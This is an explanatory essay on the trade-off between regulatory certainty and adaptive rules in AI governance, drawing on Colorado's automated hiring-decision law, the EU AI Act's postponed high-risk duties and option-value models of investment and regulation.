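# Regulatory certainty and adaptive rules in AI governance

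## What regulatory certainty and adaptive rules mean

Regulatory certainty is the extent to which a firm can know in advance what a law will require of it, when the duties begin, how officials will enforce them and how long they will last. An adaptive rule includes a planned way to change it as evidence arrives. Governments often want both, but a rule that officials can revise next year is harder for a firm to plan around than a fixed one. The conflict is acute in artificial intelligence because the technology changes within months, while the firms that build or buy it commit money for years. Much of that money is a sunk cost, which the firm cannot recover after spending it.

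### A hiring tool in Colorado

Suppose an employer in Denver, at the end of October 2026, is deciding whether to sign a three-year licence for software that scores job applicants. Besides the fee, it would pay to connect the software to its personnel records and train its recruiters, and it could not recover that money if it later dropped the tool. From 1 January 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will govern hiring decisions that use the scores. The employer will have to tell applicants that it uses such a tool and, when it rejects someone, explain in plain language within thirty days what part the software played. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong personal data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have a human reconsider the decision.

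All of this applies only if the software's output "materially influences" the decision. The act defines that phrase loosely (the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome) and allows the state's attorney general to refine it. The attorney general must also write rules on the explanations and the human review by the day the duties begin. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the office filed a first draft on 11 August and planned a revised one by 23 September. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (a business lobby), gives the revised draft's date as 6 October. In it, Crenshaw (2026) expected the final rules only shortly before the start date, so the employer has to decide whether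 to sign without them.

Colorado is one of several American states with their own AI laws. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), and California and New York also have laws aimed at developers of the largest models. The European Union instead has a single regulation for all its member countries, the AI Act of 2024. It bans some practices and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which are those used in listed sensitive areas or products. The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes CV-sorting software among them, so a European branch of the Denver employer would face much the same question.

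### Four kinds of uncertainty

Regulatory uncertainty covers several different gaps in what a firm knows, and a firm can have one without the others.

Content uncertainty is doubt about what the rule requires. Ogletree Deakins (2026), an employment law firm, reported that the attorney general was still asking the public how to define "materially influence" and how to divide duties between an employer and its software vendor. The October draft presumes material influence whenever the output concerns the applicant, the recruiter looked at it, and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw objects that this presumption would cover a recruiter who read the whole file and independently reached the same view, although the draft lets the employer rebut it with evidence of independent review. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules, so the final text could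 be stricter or looser than the draft.

The date a law takes effect can also be uncertain, even when the statute states it. Davis Polk, a law firm, says the Colorado act takes effect on 1 January 2027 provided that the attorney general finishes the rules by then, but the act's own effective-date clause contains no such condition. In Europe, firms had prepared for the AI Act's high-risk duties to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act nine days before that date. Stand-alone systems such as hiring software now have until 2 December 2027, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

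Enforcement uncertainty concerns what officials will do about violations. Colorado's attorney general has told firms that the office will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they come into compliance. Crenshaw complains that the statement does not bind the office and gives no examples of what it covers. The act allows sixty days to fix a violation, but only if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, and the office can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of an additional post. An employer might infer from this, perhaps wrongly, that investigations will be rare. Courts can also block enforcement, as a federal court temporarily did in April 2026 with Colorado's previous AI law (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

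That previous law illustrates durability uncertainty, or doubt about how long a rule will last. Governor Polis signed it in May 2024. Its start date slipped from February to June 2026, and then the legislature replaced it, according to Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm. An employer that had spent those two years building a risk-management programme was preparing for a duty that the new act leaves out, as Davis Polk notes. The replacement may not be safe either. A presidential executive order has set up a task force to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) regard this effort as another source of uncertainty.

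Which gap matters most depends on what the firm is buying. Durability hardly matters for a one-month trial of the scoring tool, but for a three-year licence it may matter more than the exact wording of the disclosure rule. Change alone does not create uncertainty. Colorado's sixty-day cure period expires on 1 January 2030, and firms can plan for that now because the date is in the act.

### Certainty and stringency

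Stringency is how much a rule demands and costs, and it varies independently of how predictable the rule is. Vinals Musquera and Brennen distinguish the two, noting that some firms reduce long-term investment when future policy is hard to predict, even though the immediate burden is not particularly high.

A rule can be both strict and certain. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical and safety uses. A ban is about as strict as a rule gets, but most employers can easily plan around it by not buying such systems. The Colorado attorney general's statement on enforcement is more lenient than the act, but firms can rely on it less. Crenshaw would prefer a binding delay of at least twelve months or, failing that, the same leniency written into the rules. This second option would leave the requirements about as strict as they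 are now but make them more predictable.

Other parts of the letter have little to do with certainty. The draft rules require an employer to name its sources of personal data, and the Chamber wants employers to list categories instead. Naming every data broker may be burdensome, but the requirement is clear. Businesses tend to complain about uncertainty and burden together, and a reform can address one without reducing the other.

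Differences between states are separate from uncertainty about what each state requires. In California, Zweifel-Keegan explains, the rules cover an automated tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. The tool is out of scope if a recruiter understands its score, weighs it with the other information and has authority to overrule it. Colorado's test is whether the output affects the outcome, so the same tool can still be in scope there. An employer that hires in both states has the added cost of satisfying two tests, but it could in principle know exactly what both require.

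Having no AI rule does not produce certainty either. Anti-discrimination law still applies to hiring decisions made with the help of software, and a legislature may pass an AI law next year.

### Precise rules and broad standards

Legal writers distinguish precise rules, which fix the required conduct in advance, from broad standards, which name a quality such as reasonableness and leave a judge or official to decide afterwards whether the conduct had it. The Colorado act uses both. Its thirty-day limit for explaining a rejection is a precise rule that anyone can check against a calendar. Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" is a standard, and nobody can yet say whether an employer with 9,000 applicants for one post must offer a review to everyone it rejects.

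A legal standard can remain in force through great changes in technology. *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* (Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund, 2024) gives the example of Sweden's Contracts Act of 1915, which still governs how parties conclude agreements even though commercial practice has changed enormously. The wording stays the same while courts apply it to new facts. The law lasts but is less specific, so a firm with an unusual case has to guess how a court would read it or pay for a lawsuit to settle the question.

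For Swedish contracts, that uncertainty is presumably modest by now, since a century of judgments and commercial habit has clarified what counts as reasonable. A new standard for AI has no past judgments to draw on. Its early users face most of the uncertainty, and if products keep changing, the first judgments may not help much with later ones. Broad rules don't always last, either. Colorado's previous law included a general duty of reasonable care, and the legislature removed it before it had applied to anyone.

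Precise rules are easier to follow, but they go out of date. The Colorado act exempts calculators and spell-checking by name. It exempts spreadsheets only if a human does the analysis and the spreadsheet does not use machine learning or large language models. These distinctions suit the office software of ten years ago, but they get harder to draw as vendors build language models into ordinary programs.

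Lawmakers can also fill in a standard with precise rules later. The act allows the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" through presumptions, examples and objective indicators, and the disputed October draft is an attempt to do this. Larsson and colleagues treat predictability as a continuum, with each element of a law adding fixity or flexibility. They conclude that a law on AI cannot avoid flexibility, which costs firms and citizens some predictability.

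### How a rule can change

Governments have eight main ways of changing what a rule requires in practice.

| Mechanism | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New statute | The legislature passes another law | Colorado's replacement of its 2024 act |
| Delegated power | A statute gives an executive body authority to change details without a new statute | The attorney general's power to clarify "materially influence" |
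| Scheduled review | An official body must reassess the rule at set intervals | The yearly check of the AI Act's list of high-risk uses |
| Trigger | A stated event or measurement changes a rule or brings it into force | Extra duties for a model once its training computation passes a set amount |
| Sunset clause | A provision ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it | The end of Colorado's cure period in 2030 |
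| Technical standard | An expert body writes detailed specifications for meeting a general legal duty | The harmonised standards that support the AI Act |
| Guidance | A regulator publishes its reading of a rule without changing the text | The European Commission's guidelines on banned practices |
| Enforcement discretion | An enforcer chooses which violations to pursue | The Colorado statement on "egregious and intentional violations" |

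A new statute can change anything, but it needs a majority. Delegated power is usually faster but covers less, and the legislature may keep a veto over it. Under Article 97 of the AI Act (2024 text, as published by the data-protection firm DATUREX), the Commission's changes take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

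A scheduled review doesn't change a rule unless someone acts on the findings. The 2024 text on the European Commission's *Article 112* page requires the Commission to assess the high-risk list and the bans once a year, and carry out a wider evaluation by August 2028 and every four years after that. The Commission reports its findings to the Parliament and the Council.

Technical standards, guidance and enforcement discretion can considerably alter a firm's obligations without changing the statute's text. Larsson and colleagues observe that supervisors sometimes expect firms to show compliance by following guidelines, such as those of the European Banking Authority, and that EU courts take such soft law into account. Ignoring a document with no legal force of its own can therefore still have serious consequences for a firm. Enforcement discretion is the fastest of these tools, because an attorney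 general can change priorities overnight, and a successor can reverse the change.

An adaptive rule specifies in advance who may change it, on what evidence or at what date, and usually within what limits. Colorado's 2024 act was not adaptive, even though the legislature later replaced it, because the act contained no plan for that change. The limits on changing an adaptive rule are a form of commitment, a term for anything that makes it difficult or impossible for a lawmaker to depart from an announced rule. The three-month veto in Article 97 is a modest example, because it stops the Commission from changing details entirely on its own.

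### Rules on uses and rules on developers

Some rules regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring or medicine. Others apply to the developers of the most capable models, whatever their customers do with them. The AI Act contains both. It regulates high-risk uses, and it has a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. This is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply.

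Colorado's act also places duties on developers, meaning the companies that make decision tools. These companies must give employers documentation on the tools' intended uses, training data and known limitations. A general chatbot falls outside the act if its usage policy forbids using it for consequential decisions and nobody markets or configures it for them.

A faulty hiring tool harms particular people one rejection at a time, so officials can compare outcomes and correct the rule as they go. Hiring decisions also long predate AI, which helps the law stay applicable as the technology changes. Colorado's definition depends on whether a computed output helps to make a decision about a person, so it fits a simple ranking formula as well as a language model. A rule on developers, by contrast, has to keep up with what models can do, such as breaking into computer systems, and that can change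 with a single release. A serious failure could cause great harm before the rule's next review date.

The concepts in developer rules have been less stable too. Larsson and colleagues found that the term "foundation models" entered the drafting of the AI Act in June 2023, more than two years after the Commission's first proposal, and had been replaced by "general-purpose AI models" by January 2024. By contrast, recruitment software was on the high-risk list from the first proposal onwards.

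Rules on uses and rules on developers also reach very different firms. Colorado's act has no minimum size and covers nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, so thousands of organisations without a compliance department may have to follow every revision. Only a few companies train the most capable models. They have far more money at stake in each decision, but they also have lawyers to follow the changes, and Vinals Musquera and Brennen think larger companies are generally better able to change course when rules are uncertain. That is some reason to tolerate more frequent change in rules on developers than in rules on uses.

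## The case for stable rules

Larger firms may cope better with changing rules, but Vinals Musquera and Brennen think that firms of every size suffer when they cannot predict the law. Their April 2026 article for the Brookings Institution answers a common complaint that privacy and AI laws suffocate innovation. They accept that laws can hinder innovation to some extent. After the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, compliance took money away from product development, and some firms turned from radically new products to small improvements. Other studies found benefits, such as growing demand for privacy technology, so Vinals Musquera and Brennen call the record on regulation mixed. They see a much clearer pattern with uncertainty, which they consider "far more disruptive to innovation than regulation itself". They recommend stable national laws,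 predictable enforcement and help for small firms. They also favour regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under supervision and relaxed or tailored rules, but only as a supplement to stable legislation.

People who disagree about how much to regulate can agree that rules should be stable. Heng argues in *Moving Beyond the Regulation/Deregulation Trap* that innovation often thrives where rules are clear and predictable, not only where there are none. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, cites scholars who expect the AI Act's legal clarity to make innovators more confident. Business groups also appeal to certainty, sometimes to argue for changing a rule. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's Brussels association, asked lawmakers to postpone the Act's high-risk duties because this would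 give companies "immediate legal certainty". According to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky opposed another proposed change, moving AI duties into separate product laws, and warned that it would create uncertainty for companies. A legislature that values certainty therefore still has to decide which rules to make stable.

Vinals Musquera and Brennen scrutinize the evidence against regulation more closely than the evidence against uncertainty. They warn that GDPR studies rely on imperfect proxies for innovation, such as patents and research spending, and that laws seldom change in isolation. But some of the studies they cite on uncertainty use the same proxies, and one concerns monetary policy, which is very different from a rule on hiring software. Others are more relevant. For example, Kwon, Youtie and colleagues found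 in *How does regulatory uncertainty shape the innovation process?* that uncertainty slowed the move from science to applications in nanomedicine. Vinals Musquera and Brennen also suggest that firms retreated from radical innovation under the GDPR partly because they were unsure how to comply. If that is right, uncertainty caused some of the harm that critics attribute to strictness, and studies of a real law cannot easily separate the two effects, though a simple model can.

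### The option to wait

A firm that can postpone an investment holds something like a financial option, which is the right to buy an asset later without an obligation to. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, developed this analogy into a general theory of investment. The theory applies when the firm cannot recover the investment's cost and can learn something useful by waiting.

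Suppose an AI tool costs a firm €10 million, which it cannot recover once spent. The tool will return €16 million if the government adopts a light rule and €6 million if it adopts a strict one, and the firm thinks these equally likely. The average return is €11 million, so investing now is worth €1 million. If the firm waits a year, it will know the rule and will buy the tool only if the rule is light, for a profit of €6 million. At an interest rate of 10%, the firm divides next year's money by 1.1 to get its value today. With a one-half chance of a light rule, waiting is worth 0.5 × 6 / 1.1, or about €2.7 million, so the firm waits even though investing now would be profitable on average.

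| What the firm expects | Value of investing now (€m) | Value of waiting a year (€m) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds of a light or strict rule, with the answer in a year | 1.0 | 2.7 | Waits |
| A certain return of €11m | 1.0 | 0.9 | Invests now |
| Even odds, but no news during the year | 1.0 | 0.9 | Invests now |
| A 0.88 probability of the light rule, with the answer in a year | 4.8 | 4.8 | Indifferent |
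| The strict rule for certain | −4.0 | 0 | Never invests |

If the return were certain to be €11 million, the firm would invest at once, because waiting would only reduce its profit. The average return is the same as before, so uncertainty alone causes the delay in this comparison. If the probability of the light rule is *p*, investing now is worth 10*p* − 4 and waiting is worth 6*p*/1.1, so the firm invests now only if *p* is at least 0.88.

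Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a similar example. A factory costs $800 to build, and the price of its product will either rise or fall by half next year. Building now is worth $300, while waiting is worth $386. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, simulated projects whose costs and benefits vary continuously, and found that under reasonable assumptions a firm may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

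This argument does not assume that the firm dislikes risk. Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, describes a trade-off between the extra returns from committing early and the information gained by waiting. It follows that an investor, even one who enjoys risk, should invest when the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the AI example, buying the tool would be a €4 million mistake under the strict rule. If that rule has a 50% chance of being adopted, waiting saves €2 million on average and costs about €0.3 million in delayed profit.

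The return under the light rule has little influence on this calculation. At even odds, it would have to rise from €16 million to €54 million before the firm invested at once, whereas raising the return under the strict rule from €6 million to about €9.5 million would be enough. On these numbers, a government that wants early investment should limit how strict the rule can become, because offering the chance of a very lenient rule would achieve much less.

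Subsidies are an expensive substitute for stable rules. Pindyck concludes that stability and credibility may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives. In the example, a lasting subsidy would have to cover nearly a third of the tool's cost before the firm stopped waiting.

The model only partly supports the idea that certainty encourages investment, because certainty about the strict rule would stop the purchase altogether. Uncertainty does not make this firm worse off, since the chance to wait is worth €2.7 million to it and a guaranteed return of €11 million would be worth only €1 million. The delay instead hurts the people who would have benefited from the tool during the year, though it protects them if the tool is dangerous.

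Waiting also makes sense only if the firm expects to learn something soon. Bernanke points out that uncertainty does not affect the investment decision if there is no prospect of resolving it soon. The employer in Denver has good reason to wait, because Colorado's final rules are due within about two months and a short delay would do little harm. A general fear that Congress will one day override state AI laws gives the employer no such reason, because there is no date to wait for. That fear may still lower the return the employer expects and so discourage it from buying the tool at all.

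### Promises that governments may not keep

A government could try to end the waiting by promising that a light rule will last. Suppose the firm believes this and spends its €10 million. The government can then impose the strict rule without losing the tool, because the firm cannot get its money back and will keep running the tool for the remaining €6 million. The public would have both the tool and the stricter protection. But a firm that foresees this will not invest, so the public will not get the tool.

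Time inconsistency arises when the policy that was best to announce is no longer best to carry out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate it with a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there and announces that it will not pay for dams. People build anyway, because they know the government will protect the houses once they exist. Patents raise a similar problem. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain most if everyone could use it freely.

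The problem arises even when a government shares the public's aims and understands the effects of its actions, as Kydland and Prescott assume. In their two-period model, people make a choice in the first period that depends partly on the policy they expect in the second. In the second period, a government doing its best from then on treats that choice as fixed and ignores how expectations of its policy affected it. The result is worse than keeping to a plan, unless expectations had no effect or the earlier choice did not matter to welfare. Kydland and Prescott blame the lack of any mechanism to make later policymakers take this effect into account. In a democracy, those policymakers may also belong to a different party.

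A promise to enforce a strict rule on time can fail for similar reasons. If most firms are unprepared when the date arrives, enforcement would disrupt many of them, and postponement starts to look sensible. Firms can predict this, so they have less reason to prepare.

The July 2026 postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties is a similar case. In November 2025 the TIC Council, which represents companies that assess compliance, told Euronews (2025) that many member states had missed the August deadline for naming their enforcement authorities. EPRS also reports delays in approving assessment bodies and a lack of harmonised standards. By February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE was warning of a "compliance cliff". Some high-risk systems now have until 2028, according to The Good Lobby, an advocacy organisation. Unprepared firms were only part of the cause, since governments and standards bodies were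 late too. But firms will consider the postponement when deciding how seriously to take the new dates.

Kydland and Prescott's argument allows a rule to change, since they observe that a policy can be a plan that depends on observable events. A government could announce in advance that a certain kind of accident will lead to stricter testing. It would keep its commitment if it tightened the rule after such an accident, but not if it did so merely because firms had already spent their money. In practice, firms may struggle to tell which reason is behind a change, since a government that wants to tighten a rule can usually point to some new evidence.

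### Compliance as an investment

Stable rules may also protect people better, because complying with a rule is an investment. A firm that takes a new duty seriously hires specialists, sets up records of how its systems behave and pays for audits. It can recover little of what it spends if the duty is dropped. A firm that doubts a duty will take effect or last therefore has much the same reason to wait as the buyer of the €10 million tool.

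When Colorado replaced its 2024 act, firms that had waited to comply benefited, because they never paid for the risk-management programme, which the new act does not require. If firms expect the legislature to change its mind again, they will not hurry to prepare for the next law.

The companies that check compliance face the same decision, because they have to train assessors before they can sell assessments. In Europe they also need formal approval, and the TIC Council complained that no assessment body could get it in a country that had not yet named its authorities. The Good Lobby reports that qualified bodies are still scarce. A postponement meant to give these bodies time to develop also delays the income that would fund that work.

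Technical standards need many users as well as time. *Standards and Innovation* (2025), the Innovation Research Caucus's review of empirical research, reports that standards can reduce uncertainty and create economies of scale. For an AI safety standard, those economies depend on many firms adopting it, and firms are less likely to adopt it if they expect the underlying legal duty to disappear.

Some suppliers of compliance services seem to have expected a slowdown after the European Commission proposed its delay. SGS's *EU Unveils AI Omnibus* (2026) told organisations not to put off their preparations. SGS, a certification company, has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells help with those preparations, but it would have had little reason to give it if it thought all its clients would keep preparing anyway.

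A lasting rule can also create a market for products that meet it. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, give the example of GSM, the mobile-phone standard that the EU made compulsory. Nokia and Ericsson had helped to develop it, and became world leaders in network equipment in the 1990s. Meyers and de Streel think that regulation could similarly direct investment towards responsible AI, provided that firms have enough time and a realistic way to adapt. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of their project, as were several public regulators.)

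Meyers and de Streel also give a counterexample. They say the GDPR has not created the thriving privacy technology industry that European lawmakers hoped for. The regulation has applied for eight years, so lack of time cannot be the explanation. Stability gives firms a reason to invest in compliance, but they may still choose the cheapest way to satisfy the text of the rules.

The safety argument also depends on what the rule requires. If a required test no longer detects the important failures, making the rule permanent would not make anyone safer, even if well-funded compliance teams carry out the test thoroughly.

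### When uncertainty speeds up investment

In the €10 million example, a strict rule hurts the firm equally whether it buys early or late, but many laws treat existing users more gently. If this one exempted tools already in use, buying now would secure the €16 million return whatever the government did later. The firm would buy at once, because its profit would be €6 million, compared with €2.7 million from waiting. The threat of a strict rule would increase the pressure to buy by raising the cost of a year's delay to €3.3 million, from about €0.5 million if the light rule were certain.

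The amended AI Act contains an exemption of this kind. According to the website Shadow AI Watch, high-risk systems that firms deploy before December 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk duties unless someone substantially changes them. The site predicts a "race to market" in areas such as hiring and credit scoring. The prediction is based on incentives, and there is no evidence yet that firms have behaved this way. If they do, the delay will have increased investment in systems that are exempt from the new duties.

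Pindyck accepts that waiting also loses much of its value when a firm has to invest quickly to pre-empt a rival. In the example, buying now and waiting would be equally good if a year's delay reduced the firm's return under the light rule from €16 million to €12.2 million. A company racing to release a new AI model could plausibly lose a larger share of its return by waiting. An employer choosing recruitment software probably would not, so uncertainty may slow the adoption of AI more than its development.

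How a policy changes can also matter. In *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, Hassett and Metcalf (1999) model a firm deciding when to invest when the future of an investment tax credit, which reduces the cost of new equipment, is uncertain. In one version of the model, the credit drifts continuously, much as a market price does. In the other, it stays constant and then jumps. Their 1994 working paper explains that real tax rates behave more like the second version, staying the same for years before a large change. Hassett and Metcalf found that with jumps, greater uncertainty can bring investment forward. A firm that can claim the credit today, and fears that the government will abolish it, has a reason to buy now.

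AI laws also tend to change in jumps, but the result does not apply to all of them. A firm that claims a tax credit keeps the benefit if the government later abolishes the scheme, so the credit works like an exemption for existing users. A new duty that covers both old and new tools does not reward firms for buying early. Such a duty is closer to the original €10 million example, in which a single large change was enough to make the firm wait.

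Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, also models a one-time change in tax policy and finds that uncertainty about it makes firms stop investing for a while. Once they know the new policy, they carry out the projects they had shelved, and investment temporarily booms. The fall in investment during the waiting period therefore overstates the loss from uncertainty. In the €10 million example, the firm still buys the tool a year later if the rule turns out to be light. If the rule is strict, it never buys the tool, but it would not have bought it under a strict rule announced at the start either.

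Lawmakers also have the option to wait. *Commitment as investment under uncertainty* treats a binding policy commitment as an irreversible investment by the government. By committing, the government gives up the chance to learn more before choosing, and that chance is more valuable when the future is more uncertain. A legislature that expects to know much more about AI in two years therefore has a reason to avoid a long commitment now, even if firms would invest more with one.

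## The case for rules that change with the evidence

Lawmakers know least about a technology when it is easiest to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in 1980, and scholars now call it the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While people can still control a technology, Collingridge wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

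When the Denver employer installs its scoring tool, perhaps nobody knows whether it marks down applicants who took years off to raise children. The evidence may be clear a few years later, but by then the employer may have built its recruitment around the tool and lost the staff who could recruit without it.

Collingridge recommended favouring decisions that people can correct cheaply once they find a mistake, a quality he called corrigibility. He also recommended keeping several technologies available, so that society does not depend on one. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought that many small units leave more options open than a few large ones with specialised and expensive infrastructure. These remedies concern the technology as much as the law, because being able to rewrite a rule quickly helps a regulator little if the firms it covers can no longer do without the product.

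The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that industrial democracies often did well. They succeeded most often where the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, as with a new kind of engine that emits known pollutants. Nuclear power and civil aviation were harder to analyse, but technically competent organisations ran them and could build in several layers of protection. Regulators struggled more when the mechanism of harm was new, when the damage depended on how people responded to the technology, or when the technology was a broad and loosely defined capability.

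A biased hiring tool is a fairly easy case under that classification, because employers discriminated long before they had software. A general-purpose model looks harder on all three counts, although supervision should be easier because few companies train the most capable ones.

Even the successes often came late. Governments began to cut pollution from cars when millions of dirty cars were already on the road. In the United States, estimated yearly deaths from coal-fired power station pollution fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this pattern of lagging and then catching up as a success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage to nature in the meantime.

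### Why broad wording may not be enough

A legislature could respond to its ignorance by writing a broad law and letting courts apply it to new facts, as Swedish courts do with the Contracts Act of 1915. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, argues that this approach cannot work for AI, because new capabilities appear unpredictably and can undermine the categories a law uses. The paper's main example is the late addition of general-purpose models to the AI Act.

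*Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) explains why the Act's original draft had no place for general-purpose models. The draft sorted AI by level of risk, but a general-purpose model may do no direct harm and only make other applications possible. Lawmakers were still negotiating, so they could add a chapter for these models. Reuel and Undheim think the Act might have been largely ineffective for them if they had become widespread after it passed. Courts could not have filled the gap by interpreting the existing rules. Deciding whether a chatbot's summary of a CV counts as an assessment of the applicant is within a court's power, but inventing a whole set of duties for model developers is not.

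Schrepel also checked eight EU digital laws, adopted between 2022 and 2024, against fourteen criteria of adaptability. About three-quarters require officials to collect some data on the law's effects. Only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only for the largest online platforms. Six use phrases such as "where appropriate" that let officials choose not to act on a review. All eight allow only the European Commission to start a revision. The AI Act does better than most, with new advisory bodies, but Schrepel considers even its yearly reviews far too slow.

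This survey scores the text of the laws and does not measure how often the EU changes them or whether the changes are good. The Commission's monopoly on proposing legislation is a general feature of EU law, and it did not prevent the EU from amending the AI Act in July 2026. But late preparation by firms and governments was a major reason for that amendment, so it is not strong evidence that the EU can respond to new information about harm.

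Schrepel would keep liability and fundamental rights in primary law, where they are hard to change, and let officials adjust technical thresholds more quickly. National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups could start a review once a predetermined threshold is met.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, are less sure that anyone yet knows what to measure. They recall that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding pressure vessels. AI regulators could be making a similar mistake. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser still reject the advice to wait until the problems are clear, which they compare to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. They see no need to choose between a bad rule now and no rule, because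 a legislature can try more than once. But political agreement is hard to reach, so rules tend to persist even as the evidence against them grows. They therefore want regulators to gather evidence and adjust a rule throughout its life.

Reuel and Undheim prefer binding minimum standards to voluntary guidelines. They would base the standards on current knowledge and then improve them. They concede that this approach could create regulatory uncertainty and allow companies to capture the regulator. Capture is an especially serious problem for adaptive rules because most of the experts on advanced AI work in the industry. The companies with the most to gain from a revision may also supply much of the evidence for it.

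Firms also change their behaviour in response to rules. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) suggests that they may pass a risk on to customers or move an activity to another jurisdiction, so harm can fall where officials are looking and rise elsewhere. The argument is theoretical and includes no measurements, but it suggests that regulators should check the effects of even a well-designed rule.

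### The regulator's option

A regulator that postpones a rule holds an option, much as a firm does when it postpones an investment. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that governments face two kinds of irreversibility. A rule against pollution may force power stations to install equipment whose cost they cannot recover, which is a reason to wait for better information. Pollution may also do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both, so governments that rely on it can adopt a policy too soon or too late.

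Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that a developer wants to build on. If people may learn later how much the land is worth in its natural state, preserving it has an extra value, because they can still build on it later but cannot restore it once they have built on it. Efficient policy will therefore generally restrict some development. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

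Companies also cannot recover most of what they spend complying with AI rules, while the harms from AI vary in how long they last. An employer can reconsider an applicant whom a faulty tool rejected, but a developer that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

In Pindyck's model of how the two irreversibilities interact, a pollutant builds up and slowly disperses, and the government chooses when to commit to a permanent cut in emissions. Greater uncertainty always leads to later action, because adopting the policy commits society to a long series of costs, while a short delay adds only a little more pollution. In one example, where the pollutant never disperses and its quantity fluctuates at random, the government should act at 5.48 million tons if the fluctuations are small, but wait until 16.21 million tons if they are large.

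This argument against early AI rules assumes that the policy's costs are entirely sunk, which Pindyck admits may be extreme. He also describes a model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which adopting a policy need not involve sunk costs. Faster learning then makes it best to pollute less at the start, but if there are sunk costs, uncertainty could raise or lower the best initial level of pollution. If a regulator can relax a rule later, the rule commits firms to less spending, which is a reason to adopt it sooner. The argument also assumes that a short delay does little harm, which is doubtful for AI because a single release of a dangerous model could do great harm.

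### What revision is worth

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) illustrates such decisions with a two-period model. A simpler model is enough to show the value of being able to revise a rule. Suppose a new kind of AI system has a 0.3 probability of causing severe harm and otherwise causes mild harm, and everyone learns which at the end of the first period. In each period, a light rule is worth 10 to society if the harm is mild and −20 if it is severe. A strict rule is worth 4 if the harm is mild and 2 if it is severe. Later benefits count as much as earlier ones.

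| Policy | Average value, first period | Average value, second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rule throughout | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Strict rule throughout | 3.4 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Light rule, then revised | 1.0 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| Strict rule, then revised | 3.4 | 7.6 | 11.0 |

The government should start with the strict rule whether or not it can revise the rule for the second period, but being able to revise it raises the total benefit from 6.8 to 11. The government should therefore want that ability unless the uncertainty it creates reduces the benefit by more than 4.2. In this example, even if firms were so unsure about the second period that the first produced no benefit at all, society would lose only 3.4. It could lose more if firms continued to hesitate in the second period.

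All of the 4.2 gain comes from relaxing the strict rule when the harm turns out to be mild. If the harm is severe, the strict rule stays in place. A government that started with the strict rule and could only tighten it would therefore gain nothing here from being able to revise it.

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for starting with the strict rule. If severe harm, once begun, continued through the second period whatever the rule, starting with the light rule would yield only 2 instead of 8.6. The government should then start with the strict rule if the probability of severe harm is above 0.12, compared with about 0.21 when it can still stop the harm later. Sunk compliance costs, the other irreversibility, favor starting with the light rule. If firms must spend 5 the first time a strict rule applies to them, starting strict yields 6 and starting light yields 7.1, because under a light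 start firms pay only if the harm proves severe. The light rule should then come first, unless the harm is also lasting.

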